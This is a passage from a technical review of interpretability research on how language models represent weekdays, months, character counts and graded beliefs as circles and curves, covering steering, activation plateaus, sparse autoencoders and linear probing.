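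The conflict is therefore about the addition itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence is against a clock with a period of 12 and in favour of several small clocks with decimal periods, so "fundamental unit of computation" is too strong a description of the month circle, at least for this model. The evidence on weekdays is less settled, because Engels and colleagues' edits had some of their clearest effects there and the numbering of the days is still unexplained. The model may also have a second way of getting the answer, since it remained well above chance without the 28 neurons and circles of natural size were not enough to control its answers.

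The model could still use the month circle after the addition, to convert 14 into February. This conversion requires taking the remainder after division by 12, which happens automatically when counting 14 steps round a circle of twelve months. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model makes this conversion, though many of its errors seem to arise there.

Feucht and colleagues also tested only one model. Neither they nor Engels and colleagues checked whether Llama 3 8B, the close relative that Engels and colleagues used, or Mistral 7B computes a sum such as 14 before answering "February". Both models have decimal circles for numbers, so they could use the same method, but GPT-2's weekday circle shows that having the circles doesn't prove a model calculates with them. Testing for transfer from month questions to ordinary sums would check this directly. Gemma 2 has a month circle too,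 but it splits numbers into separate digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such models to need extra steps for addition. Feucht and colleagues also left out questions that count backwards, such as "what month is four months before July?", and questions about the distance between two months.

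## Whether points between the categories mean anything

A smooth closed curve will fit the points for the seven weekdays whether or not a model uses the gaps between them. If the gaps have meaning, the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday might stand for midnight, or for doubt about which of the two days it is. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim count a circle as continuous only if ordinary inputs sometimes produce activations in the gaps and those activations affect the model's output as intermediate values would.

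### Very late on Monday

Engels and colleagues noted that the days in their plots clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To test whether Mistral 7B's activations could fall in those gaps, they gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days. They plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane where those for the day names alone vary most. The "very early" phrases lay closer to the previous day and the "very late" ones closer to the next day. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

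This partly meets the first requirement, since the phrases moved the activations off the clusters in the expected directions. But the researchers did not compare these phrases with ones unrelated to time, and they did not test whether the model uses the shift. Their steering experiment with points across the whole plane cannot settle this either, because they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each point, which is always one of the seven even if the point means nothing.

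### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues made a fuller case for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer. They then averaged the activations for questions with the same answer to get one point for each day.

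They reduced the points to 64 dimensions with PCA and joined them with a periodic cubic spline. Between neighbouring days, each coordinate of the curve is a cubic polynomial in the angle around the circle. The pieces meet at the days with the same slope and curvature, including where the last piece joins the first. The curve passes exactly through the seven averages, and everything between them is interpolated because every question has a whole day as its answer.

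The usual way to steer from one day's average, h₀, to another's, h₁, is in a straight line:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

Wurgaft and colleagues moved the angle instead. If s(u) is the point on the curve at angle u, their path is

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

In both formulas, t runs from 0 to 1. If the days are evenly spaced, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154, Tuesday is a third of the way along the curved path. The researchers inserted 50 points from each path into the model and recorded the probability of each day, averaged over 16 prompts.

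On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. The higher harmonics are a likely reason. On a flat circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.97 from both of them but only 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, so Tuesday and Wednesday should be more probable there. In the earlier six-dimensional example based on word counts, the midpoint is 0.66 from Monday and Thursday but 0.90 from Tuesday and Wednesday, and the straight path never comes close to either of the days in between.

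To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time through the model's average output distributions for the seven answers. At each step, they measured how far the steered output p was from the nearest point q on that curve,

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They then added up the distances over the whole path. The other three tasks used months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages:

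| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path was clearly better than the straight line on every task, but some of the difference may come from how much of the activation each method replaced. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, while curved steering replaced only the 64-dimensional part and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation.

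The standard of naturalness is also partly an interpolation, because the curve of outputs is another spline through seven averages. A low score between Tuesday and Wednesday means only that the steered output resembles a smooth blend of two typical outputs, not that the model produces such a blend without steering. The same problem affects the reported correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves for weekdays, since most of the points compared were interpolated.

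A search in the opposite direction gives better evidence. The researchers chose a path along the curve of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The search did not use the activation curve, so the method did not guarantee this match. The result shows that layer 28 has a curved route along which the output changes gradually, but layer 28 is close to the output and may not be typical of the rest of the model.

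### Plateaus in activation space

Gupta and colleagues based their main test on activation plateaus, which are stretches where changing an early activation has almost no effect later in the network. To find one, a researcher takes two prompts that differ only in their last word, gradually changes the early activation of one into that of the other, and measures a later layer or the output. Often almost nothing changes for most of the way, and then the output switches abruptly.

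Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that the effect depends on the prompts. The output of a small Qwen2 model switched sharply on the way from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very", but changed at a nearly constant rate from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust". The researchers concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions and similar ones share a region. Untrained models had no plateaus, and the boundaries between regions sharpened with training and model size. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

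A plateau, where small changes to an activation have little effect, may be a sign that the model produces such activations naturally. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the directions of a sparse autoencoder and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) treats plateaus as a form of error correction, in which later layers suppress small disturbances. On this view, the model probably does not naturally produce a point that is very sensitive to small changes.

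In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter and their boundaries sharper with more layers between the change and the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held the output of every MLP constant, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

The effect builds up over layers. Suppose x is the position between state A at 0 and state B at 1, and each layer maps x to 3x² − 2x³, which pulls points slightly towards the nearer end. A point at 0.40 moves to 0.35 after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.03 after five. With one layer left, the output still depends on the starting position, but with five left, most points below the midpoint end up close to A. Real layers are less regular, but steering along the same path can still look smooth near the end of a network and step-like near the beginning.

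### Seven steps around the circle

To apply this to weekdays, Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 140 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" as prompts, because a question that asks for a weekday might itself force the model to pick one. Weekday names received 74 per cent of the next-token probability in Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, compared with 2 per cent in these sentences.

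For a prompt whose activation at the weekday is a, the steered activation is

x = a + s(u) − c

where c is the average for the day named in the prompt. This replaces the typical contribution of that day with a point on the curve and keeps everything else about the sentence. The researchers then moved u round the circle in equal steps and measured the effect at the end of the sentence.

Both the output and the activation at layer 28 changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly in the gaps between them. This contrast grew from layer to layer, as it does for other plateaus.

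The researchers next measured sensitivity across the whole disc, at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. They used the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how a tiny change in each coordinate at layer 2 affects each coordinate at layer 28. To combine sensitivity in all directions into one number, they took the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. This number had seven low points, one at each day, and the low regions extended outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

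The next table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the circle | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

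The effect is large along the circle in Llama and Mistral but modest in other directions. Across all directions together, the gaps between days in Llama are only 12 per cent more sensitive than the days. GPT-2 XL shows almost no pattern except along the circle. So the results support seven separate states in the two larger models, but the evidence for them in GPT-2 XL is weak.

The same team repeated the test on Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions. Steering the starting day at layer 2 again changed the output in seven steps, while steering at the answer position at layer 28 changed it smoothly. Few layers remain after layer 28, so moving gradually along the curve there gradually shifts probability from one day to the next. The smooth change is therefore little evidence about whether the points between days are meaningful in earlier layers.

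These two experiments differ in position as well as depth. Steering at the starting day worked in about 70 per cent of cases up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22, while steering at the answer position did not work before layer 18. One experiment therefore changes the day in the question and the other changes the answer. Depth is still the likelier explanation for the steps, because Shinkle and Heimersheim found the same dependence on depth when they varied only the layers.

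### Clock times

Even with the steps, positions between the days could still represent some quantity, most obviously time of day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" with 22 different hours and all seven days. Both variables were easy to find in the activations at the weekday, but in different directions. The first principal component mostly tracked the hour. The weekday circle lay in the plane of the second and third components, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

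The small remainder moved in the direction Engels and colleagues had found, with early hours nearer the previous day and late hours nearer the next. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If position on the circle advanced at a constant rate through the week, with each day's average at noon, 11 p.m. would be about 24 degrees past that average. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size, so a shift of a few degrees is not evidence that the circle represents the time of day.

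They then tested whether the model uses the shift. For sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they calculated the average predicted hour from 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. On a continuous weekly clock, the same move would represent 12 hours.

The team also computed the average difference between "late" and "early" activations and removed the part that ran along the circle. Moving the same distance along the remaining direction shifted the predicted hour 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The method could therefore detect a change in time, so the null result on the circle is informative. The model represents the hour, but along a direction outside the circle. However, this result comes from Llama, while Engels and colleagues studied Mistral.

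### Doubt between two days

The gaps might instead represent uncertainty. This would fit the smooth transfer of probability that Wurgaft and colleagues found, since the model might pass from "Monday" through "Monday or Tuesday" to "Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the wording from complete confidence in one day to complete confidence in the other, and read the activations at layer 28 on the final full stop.

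As the sentence became less certain about which of two days was meant, the activations moved towards the centre but stayed close to the direction of one of the days. When the sentence made both days equally likely, the activations were on average 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when it indicated one day with certainty. For days two apart, their distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. The average angle from the nearest day differed little between the two cases (0.19 and 0.22 of the angle between adjacent days). When the sentence made the second day more likely, 76 to 95 per cent of activations lay in that day's direction from the centre.

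This also rules out an average of the two days, at least for days that are two or three apart. On a regular heptagon, the average of Monday and Wednesday points at Tuesday, which the sentence excludes. Averaging the activations over many sentences could falsely suggest a point between the two days, because the mean of one cluster near Monday and another near Wednesday lies between them. The researchers avoided this by examining the two clusters separately. They found the same pattern with five other wordings, including percentages and odds, although clusters for neighbouring days overlapped too much to separate cleanly.

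Wurgaft and colleagues had already found a compatible result in Llama 3.1 70B. When they grouped weekday questions by the size of the number to be added, from 1–5 up to 16–20, each group formed its own circle. The model was less certain about larger numbers, and this difference in certainty appeared as a move from one circle to another, while the position around each circle still gave the day. Both results suggest that models encode confidence partly as distance from the center.

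### Weekdays in ordinary text

The points between categories could represent something other than time or doubt. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and plotted the other 32,799.

The activations for a single day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 of the circle's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the clusters overlapped in the plot. This overlap seemed to favour continuity, but the scatter could arise in two ways. The preceding words might move the activation for "Tuesday" part of the way towards Wednesday, or they might shift the activations for all seven days in the same direction without changing how they relate to each other.

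*Circles, Harmonics and Shells* separated these explanations by replacing the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven activations with the same preceding text. Subtracting their average removes any shift they share but would leave a rotation in place. Afterward, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven distinct clusters appeared. Context had mostly shifted the whole heptagon, and sometimes changed its size, without rotating it.

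This result is especially useful evidence against continuity because it doesn't depend on the spline or on how we interpret the plateaus. But it requires reading the activation at the weekday itself, before the model has seen any later words. At later positions in these excerpts, the circle shrinks to about a tenth of its size and the day becomes hard to read from the activation.

### How far the sensitivity test can be trusted

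Low sensitivity is only indirect evidence that an activation is natural. Gupta and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand what causes plateaus or whether they reliably identify natural activations. The high sensitivity in the gaps might also be specific to the spline, since another curve through the same seven points would cross different parts of activation space. They accept this possibility but point out that it would be a problem for anyone steering along such a curve.

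The output vocabulary could also create seven steps at the output, even if the internal circle were continuous, because a model has separate tokens for the weekdays but none for the points between them. The researchers tested this by excluding the 14 weekday tokens (seven names, with and without a leading space) from the output distribution. The overall effect became considerably smaller but the seven peaks remained, so the weekday names amplify the pattern but do not fully explain it. The researchers also found the pattern in random sets of tokens, and the tokens that followed it most regularly were unrelated to weekdays.

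Weekdays are discrete. English has seven names for them, and people seldom need a value between two, so the results do not show that other curves are broken up in the same way. The team leaves variables such as colour for future work.

### Variables with values in between

The number of characters in a line of text is a good comparison. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has used since the last line break, although its input is tokens of varying length.

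The researchers averaged the activations at layer 2 separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between them. Character counts are whole numbers, but there are so many of them that no large gaps remain. Nobody had to guess what the model does between 40 and 50, because ordinary text supplies 41, 42 and the rest. (The curve also has a description in terms of ten overlapping features, which matters for the linear representation hypothesis.)

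Position on this curve also affects the model's output. In a prompt where the line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they made the replacement only within the six dimensions. The character count therefore meets both requirements that the weekday circle fails, because natural inputs fill the curve and different positions on it act as different counts.

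Graded beliefs are a more abstract example. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. When the researchers kept the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the activations formed a smooth curve.

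Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes to identify each mean and found that the probes also varied smoothly. For instance, the probe for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400 without further training. They note that this would not normally work with probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, since nothing continuous connects these animals.

Intermediate values have a definite meaning here, so the results of steering can be checked against a correct answer. Halfway between distributions with means of 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, the model should predict numbers with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Steering in a straight line produced a mean of 500 but too wide a spread, as would an even mixture of the two original distributions, which has a standard deviation of 224. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. A point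 halfway between Monday and Tuesday can't be checked this way, because nobody knows what the model should output there.

Even with a continuous variable, a model need not follow the curve when its estimate changes. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions also became much more spread out and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. This uncertainty took the model off the curve of confident estimates, so it did not simply pass through a confident estimate of 500. Uncertainty about a weekday has a somewhat similar effect, moving an activation inwards instead of around the circle.

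Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer, where weekdays also look smooth, so their steering result alone cannot show that earlier layers treat the mean as continuous. The interpolated probes are better evidence because they do not rely on the output. A more direct comparison would apply Gupta and colleagues' sensitivity test to the character count or to these beliefs, starting from an early layer. If sensitivity stayed roughly constant along those curves, the seven low points on the weekday circle would be stronger evidence of separate states. If the continuous curves also had steps, the test could not distinguish separate states from a continuous variable.

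## Whether curved arrangements contradict the linear representation hypothesis

The weekday circle and the character-count curve both take up more than one dimension, and researchers disagree about whether this contradicts the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list the circle as a counterexample to the strong version, which says that every feature has a single direction. Yao and colleagues describe the same circle as compatible with linearity. Both groups can be right because they are testing different claims.

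The circle even meets the definition of linear representation that Lee and colleagues propose for future work. Under that definition, a network represents a feature linearly if a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, predicts the feature within a chosen tolerance. A variable with several values has one such sum per value, and the prediction is the value with the highest sum. For weekdays on a circle, seven probes, one pointing at each weekday, always give the right day the highest score.

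### Four claims and four shapes

The next table compares four claims with the circle, the curve and two codes that use distance. The first of these codes is in BlueDot's puzzle model, where texts that mention a country lie near the centre of a plane. The second is the onion code of small recurrent networks, where the length of a symbol's vector gives its position in a sequence.

| Claim | Weekday circle | Character-count curve | Country disc | Onion code |
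|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature has a single direction | Only if each day is a feature | Only if each range of counts is a feature | No | No |
| Features of one or more dimensions add together | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A longer vector means more of the same | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A linear probe can read the feature | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first row depends on what counts as a feature. Each day has its own direction on the circle, but "weekday" as a whole has no single direction, so the circle refutes the strong version only if the whole variable counts as one feature. Choosing smaller features doesn't help with the country disc, because "mentions a country" is already a yes-or-no property.

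The disc also fails the test in the second row, because mentioning a country moves food sentences in one direction and other sentences in the opposite direction, so no fixed vector represents "country". Treating country, food and sentiment as a single multi-dimensional feature would avoid this failure, but if researchers can merge features whenever they don't add, every arrangement passes the test.

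The second and third rows are Olah's two conditions for linearity, addition and scaling. Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah, apply them to curves by taking a ray from zero through each point. For the character count, they interpret the vector's length as the model's confidence in its estimate. On this account, "linear" describes how features add and scale, and their directions can trace any shape.

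A linear change of coordinates can distort these shapes without changing the answers in the last row. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible linear map preserves lines and planes but not lengths or angles. Such a map can squash the weekday circle into an ellipse, but a straight cut can still separate any one day from the other six. A cluster surrounded by a ring also stays surrounded, so no such map makes the country disc readable by a linear probe.

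### The curve as the unit

The strongest case for treating the whole variable as one feature comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They keep the additive formula but let each term be a point on a curve or surface:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, the function fᵢ places it in activation space, and only a few of the many possible terms are present at once. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the 2022 formula. They argue that distances between values carry meaning, which a list of separate directions leaves out. For example, the list would contain Monday, Tuesday and Thursday without recording that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

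Circles, Harmonics and Shells examines nine variables in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours. For several of these, moving the activation in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next gradually changed the model's answers. This suggests that the model uses the arrangement as well as storing it. But the path between neighbouring averages was a straight line, which would also be possible if the model represented each day with its own direction, since Wednesday's could weaken as Thursday's strengthened. The experiment therefore does not show that the curve is a better unit of description than seven separate directions.

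Their argument for keeping addition is more decisive. An alternative to addition is a dictionary of landmarks, in which each activation is a weighted average of a few stored points. If a text contains both a weekday and a month, every landmark must represent a combination, such as "Monday in March". Covering every combination takes 84 landmarks, compared with 19 directions if the day and the month add. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such landmarks stay a fixed distance from the separate manifolds, so the dictionary cannot recover the weekday circle alone.

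### How a sparse autoencoder divides a circle

A sparse autoencoder adds directions together, but training encourages it to divide a circle among many of them, as Engels and colleagues found on artificial data. It can use only positive coefficients, so two directions at right angles cover just a quarter of a circle around zero, enough for at most two of the seven weekdays. A constant offset could shift the whole circle into the region they cover. Three directions 120 degrees apart cover the whole circle, with at most two active at a time. Seven directions, one for each day, can reproduce every day with only one active.

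For a point between two days, the autoencoder can mix the two neighbouring directions. If the weight on one falls at the same rate as the weight on the other rises, the reconstruction follows the straight edge of a heptagon. Halfway between two days, its distance from the centre is 0.90 of the circle's radius. More directions would make the polygon smoother but divide the circle into more pieces.

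Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small group of directions, no more than the number of dimensions the manifold fills, reproduces every point. In shattering, each direction is active only on its own stretch of the manifold. In dilution, many directions with overlapping stretches are active together, so the group is much larger than necessary. They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions, including that the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular. They assume an idealised way of choosing the coefficients, however, and a trained encoder may produce worse ones.

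They first tested this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point combined four of the shapes in a 128-dimensional space, and the autoencoders had 512 directions. A few directions reproduced each shape best when the autoencoder could use about four directions per data point. As this limit rose, more redundant directions became active for each data point.

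For Llama, the researchers trained autoencoders of five common types on 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and most types had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active at once. Of the 25 autoencoders listed, the researchers analysed only the 16 that explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in held-out activations. For each variable, they chose directions one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variation. If the autoencoders had captured the manifolds, the reconstruction would have stopped improving once the number of directions matched the number of dimensions. On average, it kept improving well beyond that point, so they classify the result as dilution.

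For weekdays, they also sampled points from the space around the circle and recorded which direction was most active at each one. The space split into one region per day. Some types of autoencoder divided it by angle, and others with straight cuts. When the variable was the year, many directions became active once every ten years, which picks out the last digit, while others responded to the decade. In either case, a researcher could not tell from a single direction that the variable formed a circle or a helix.

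These pieces may also be hard to regroup. Engels and colleagues searched for circles by clustering dictionary directions that point in similar ways. Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with four measures based on which directions are active together, using the top three directions for each of weekdays, colours and temperature. Similarity of direction failed to separate the three groups. One of the two best measures was an Ising model, which estimates whether two directions tend to be active together or exclude each other after accounting for all the others.

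The higher harmonics are one possible explanation, because they make the directions of neighbouring days less similar. On a flat circle, these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62. In the earlier six-dimensional example, it is only 0.18 after subtracting the average of the seven days. The test used only nine directions, chosen with the help of labels, but the Ising model also worked without labels. It recovered the groups for colours, temperature and political bias, and found a new one that tracks measurement error in scientific text. The researchers still call this kind of regrouping a workaround, because it depends on how well the autoencoder divided the manifold.

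### The curve as many separate features

The opposite view is that the small pieces are the real features and the curve is a pattern in how they occur together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the ordinary linear formula,

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + …

where f(x) is the model's vector for a text x, each aᵢ is a direction and each strength zᵢ is zero or positive. They assume that at most K strengths are above zero for any text, and that the directions differ enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the vector. They then prove that the list of features is essentially unique. Any shorter list that still describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many features for some of them.

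They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for "tree beside a pavement" would save space in a small vocabulary, but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, one for the combination and one to cancel the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient once the person sees trees both with and without a pavement.

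A second theorem makes the theory testable. As a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, it should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common, and keep those it has already found. If autoencoders instead invented new features at every size, the theory would be in trouble. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on the outputs of two text-embedding models, using 90 million texts. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. These are the main results:

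| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones | About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in all five larger ones |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA |
| Large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow features | Average recovery at every level of three hierarchies was best with the largest or second-largest dictionary |

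The third prediction is about a known problem with sparse autoencoders: a broad feature seems to vanish as the dictionary grows. In one model, a feature for words beginning with "a" became less complete at intermediate sizes, where directions for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed parts of it, and returned at the largest sizes. The loss at intermediate sizes disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many directions per text as the largest ones. The number of directions active at once therefore affects this problem, as it affected the capture of manifolds.

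To show that the theory can accommodate curves, Peng and colleagues rebuilt two of them from a few features in the largest dictionary. For the 366 dates of a leap year, they selected twelve month-related features, discarded their directions, and ran PCA on how strongly each feature was active for each date. The result resembled the arrangement of dates in the full embeddings. For colours, they used eight features and 374 bright, saturated colours written as hex codes, and the activations again reproduced the arrangement in the embeddings. The colour features also responded to colour words in several languages and to paintings, so they represent more than patterns in the hex codes.

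The researchers discarded the feature directions, so the curves in these plots can come only from features being active together. If each date activated only its own month's feature, and did so equally strongly for every month, the twelve groups would be equally far apart, forming a regular simplex with no calendar order. That order can appear only if the activations overlap, for example if dates in late January also slightly activate the February feature.

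This reconstruction is weaker evidence than the tests on dictionary size, partly because the researchers chose the features and filtered the colours after looking at the data. An autoencoder also calculates each activation from a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, setting small and negative results to zero. If the dates already lie on a circle in the embedding, features whose weights point towards different parts of the circle will activate on overlapping ranges of dates, in calendar order. The plots would then show a curve whether the twelve features produce the circle or the circle produces the features. Peng and colleagues claim only that curves are consistent with their theory, and the plots support that.

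The uniqueness proof also requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that vary freely, but a curved arrangement can restrict which combinations and strengths occur. A passage can mention both January and February, but the activation at a single month name usually represents only one of them. If the features were the sine and cosine of the date, on a circle of fixed radius, knowing one would leave at most two possible values for the other. Both embedding models represent whole passages, and the researchers leave the internal activations of language models for later work.

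The 70 per cent figure also does not settle the dispute with Bhalla and colleagues, who expect dictionaries to divide the same manifold in different but equally valid ways. It is an average over all kinds of features, and those that lie along curves could be among the 30 per cent that did not persist. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found only weak agreement between the directions that different autoencoders learned, but close agreement in how the autoencoders' activations arranged the points of a given manifold.

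### Two descriptions of the character count

The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits both views. Using a dictionary of 10 million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over its own range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 for one and about 45 to 65 for another. The ranges widen as the count increases, and two features are active for most counts. The count can be read from which features are active and how strongly.

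The same activations also form a single curve in six dimensions. To compare the two descriptions, the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone. The rebuilt curve closely followed the averages for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the ten feature directions, as expected from a curve made of short pieces. Apart from this small error, the two descriptions contain the same information.

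The curve and feature descriptions differ in how simply they explain what the model does next. To predict a line break, the model compares the current count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width and the match is strongest near the end of the line. In terms of features, the same operation is a long list of interactions between individual count and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax".

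The geometric description also led the researchers to predict that the model had more than one such head. They reasoned that the output of the first one they found would not curve enough to distinguish all the possible numbers of remaining characters. With that head alone, for instance, 5 remaining characters would look much like 17. They then found several others, each with a different offset.

But the researchers found the features before the curve. They had started with probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned only from the features that the model keeps the current count separate from the line width. This is a good argument for using both descriptions, since researchers can use a dictionary of features to find a variable they hadn't thought to look for, then use a curve to explain more simply how the model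 uses it.

The ten features are also less arbitrary than the polygon example might suggest. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, although some features split further by line width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line fixes where the divisions fall. A smooth circle has no starting point, so its divisions might fall in different places each time a dictionary is trained. For weekdays, the seven clusters that Gupta and colleagues found could fix the divisions.

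### Presence and value

Whether a ring is better described as separate features or as one variable may depend on what the network stores. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, such as the word "December", from value-coding features, which record a number, such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle. In a presence code, a ring appears because related items occur together and their directions overlap, whereas in a value code it appears because the network needs the coordinates, even if the items never occur together more often than chance.

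The team demonstrated value coding in two small networks. One did modular addition. The other received two of the 1,000 most populous American cities and had to say where one lay relative to the other, such as north-west. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two cities or numbers were correlated. In the city network, a linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then edited the embeddings and measured accuracy:

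| What remained in the embeddings | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the coordinates | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the coordinates | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Keeping only the coordinates meant replacing over 90 per cent of the dimensions with their averages. The networks therefore relied almost entirely on the map coordinates in one case and on sines and cosines in the other.

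Prieto and colleagues treat both kinds of feature as linear because a linear probe can read either. But only value coding raises doubts about the original additive formula, which multiplies each direction Wᵢ by a strength xᵢ.

In a presence code, x₁ might be 1 if "January" occurs and 0 otherwise. If a passage mentions both January and March, its representation includes the vectors for both months. The directions W may form a ring, but each x still measures how strongly one property is present, which is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis.

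In a value code for the time of year, x₁ is the cosine of an angle and x₂ its sine. The sum is still correct, but the two numbers don't measure the strength of anything. A cosine of 0 does not mean that the date is absent, and the two numbers can't vary independently because their squares always add up to 1. Adding two values also fails to represent both. For example, January and March are 60 degrees apart on the circle, and their sum points exactly at February. A presence code in two dimensions has the same ambiguity. Extra dimensions can remove it there, but not in a value code, which can represent only one date at a time. The additive version can accommodate a value code only by treating the sine and cosine as one two-dimensional feature, as Olah does.

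The two kinds are harder to tell apart in a language model, as Prieto and colleagues acknowledge. Word co-occurrence could arrange the presence features for the months in a ring, and a later layer could still use the angle on that ring as a value.

### Consequences for probing and steering

A failed linear probe shows that no weighted sum of those activations, at that layer and on those inputs, predicts the chosen labels well. The information may be missing, or the labels may not match the distinctions the model represents. In the Othello network, probes for black and white did poorly, while probes for "mine" and "yours" did very well. The values that share a label may also be scattered around a circle, so that no straight cut separates them from the rest. Other features may interfere, the probe may have had too few examples, or the code may be radial.

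These explanations call for different checks. Relabelling the data tests for the Othello problem, and probing each value separately tests for a scattered set. A quadratic probe or a small neural network can test for a radial code. But a more powerful probe may compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. Hewitt and Manning, whom Lee and colleagues cite, used a linear probe for sentence structure so that the probe would not learn to parse sentences on its own. If only a non-linear probe succeeds, researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses the same information.

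A linear probe's failure at one layer is also weak evidence that it will fail at the next. In the puzzle model, the accuracy of a linear probe for "country" fell to chance at the middle layer and recovered at the next. Someone who probed only the middle layer could have concluded that the model had discarded the information.

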